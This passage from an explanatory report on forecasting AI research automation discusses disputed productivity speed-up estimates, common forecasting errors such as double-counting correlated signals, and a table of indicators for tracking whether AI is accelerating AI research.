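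He also disputes the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question: how much of their headcount would they give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model? The median answer was 40%, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This is a useful check on casual self-reports, but it probably understates AI's help because the baseline was a model that was already useful rather than no AI.

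Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind rejoined the leading AI labs in late 2026, which would be surprising if better internal models already gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage. He accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind. His arguments lower the probability of a transition in 2027 more than the probability of one by 2030.

### Common errors

Several mistakes can ruin a forecast even when the data are good.

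**Extending a hyperbola to its singularity.** It would be a mistake to quote Roodman's 2047, the date when a fitted curve reaches infinity, as a forecast for the economy. In the time-horizon example, where each doubling takes 10% less time, the horizon passes 14,000 working years about four months before the singular date, and no test could measure a horizon that long. It is more sensible to forecast when the trend will reach a level that matters, such as a horizon of one working year.

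A forecast can mistake a one-time rise in pace for a trend. Suppose a company's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9 in a year. The data so far fit both a one-time rise and continuing growth. If the pace stays at 1.9, the next three years will bring 5.7 years of progress at the old pace. If it rises 1.9-fold again every year, they will bring 23.5.

**Correlated signals should not be counted as independent evidence.** Lifland and colleagues and Christiano both relied on METR's assessment, and Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, shortened his forecast further after hearing Christiano. Someone who treats these as independent opinions counts the same evidence three times. Most methods in the November update also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability of a transition and sees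 five signals, each twice as likely if a transition is coming as if one is not. The probability should rise to 89% if the signals are independent, but only to 33% if all five repeat the same one.

A forecast needs a clearly defined event. Christiano's one-in-three estimate is for superintelligence within a year, and the superforecasters' 8% is for a threefold acceleration before 2029. Both could be right, and averaging them would not estimate the probability of either event.

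### Indicators worth tracking

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. The paper stresses that no single measure tracks automation perfectly, so the measures work best together. The first five indicators below come from its list, and the others come from the mathematics of feedback loops and from METR's pilot.

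| Indicator | Reading that should raise the forecast | Reading that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials of researchers with and without AI | Large gains in choosing experiments as well as in coding | Gains only where a computer can check the answer |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on both coding and judging results | Time saved on coding goes into checking AI's work |
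| Number of researchers | Progress speeds up while hiring slows | Progress slows when hiring does |
| Division of computing power between experiments, training and other uses | Progress speeds up without faster growth in experiments | The speed-up follows the growth in experiments |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing rather than staff | Rises because AI replaces staff | Stays flat, or rises only because experiments cost more |
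| Pace on one index, measured at equal intervals | Each rise is larger than the last, at several companies | The pace settles at about twice the old one |
| Time between generations of models | Falls from months towards weeks | Stays at several months |
| Open-ended research projects lasting a month | AI beats human researchers | AI does the engineering but researchers reject the results |

Several of these readings are ambiguous on their own. For example, a company may stop hiring because AI does the work or because it has run out of money. If hiring slows while progress accelerates and computing power for experiments grows at its usual rate, a stronger feedback loop becomes the most likely explanation.

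Chan and colleagues think it is relatively easy for companies to track headcount, the division of computing power and the share of spending on computing. Outsiders can estimate the first two from public sources. For commercially sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. Such totals would help forecasters distinguish an industry-wide acceleration from one company catching up.

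A forecaster should decide in advance how much each possible reading would change the forecast. In the worked example, a third measurement of the pace might show a rise that is four times as likely with a returns ratio of 1.5 as with 0.75. The probability of the higher ratio would then rise from 50% to 80%, and the forecast from 19% to 30%. A reading four times as likely with the lower ratio would instead cut the forecast to 8%.
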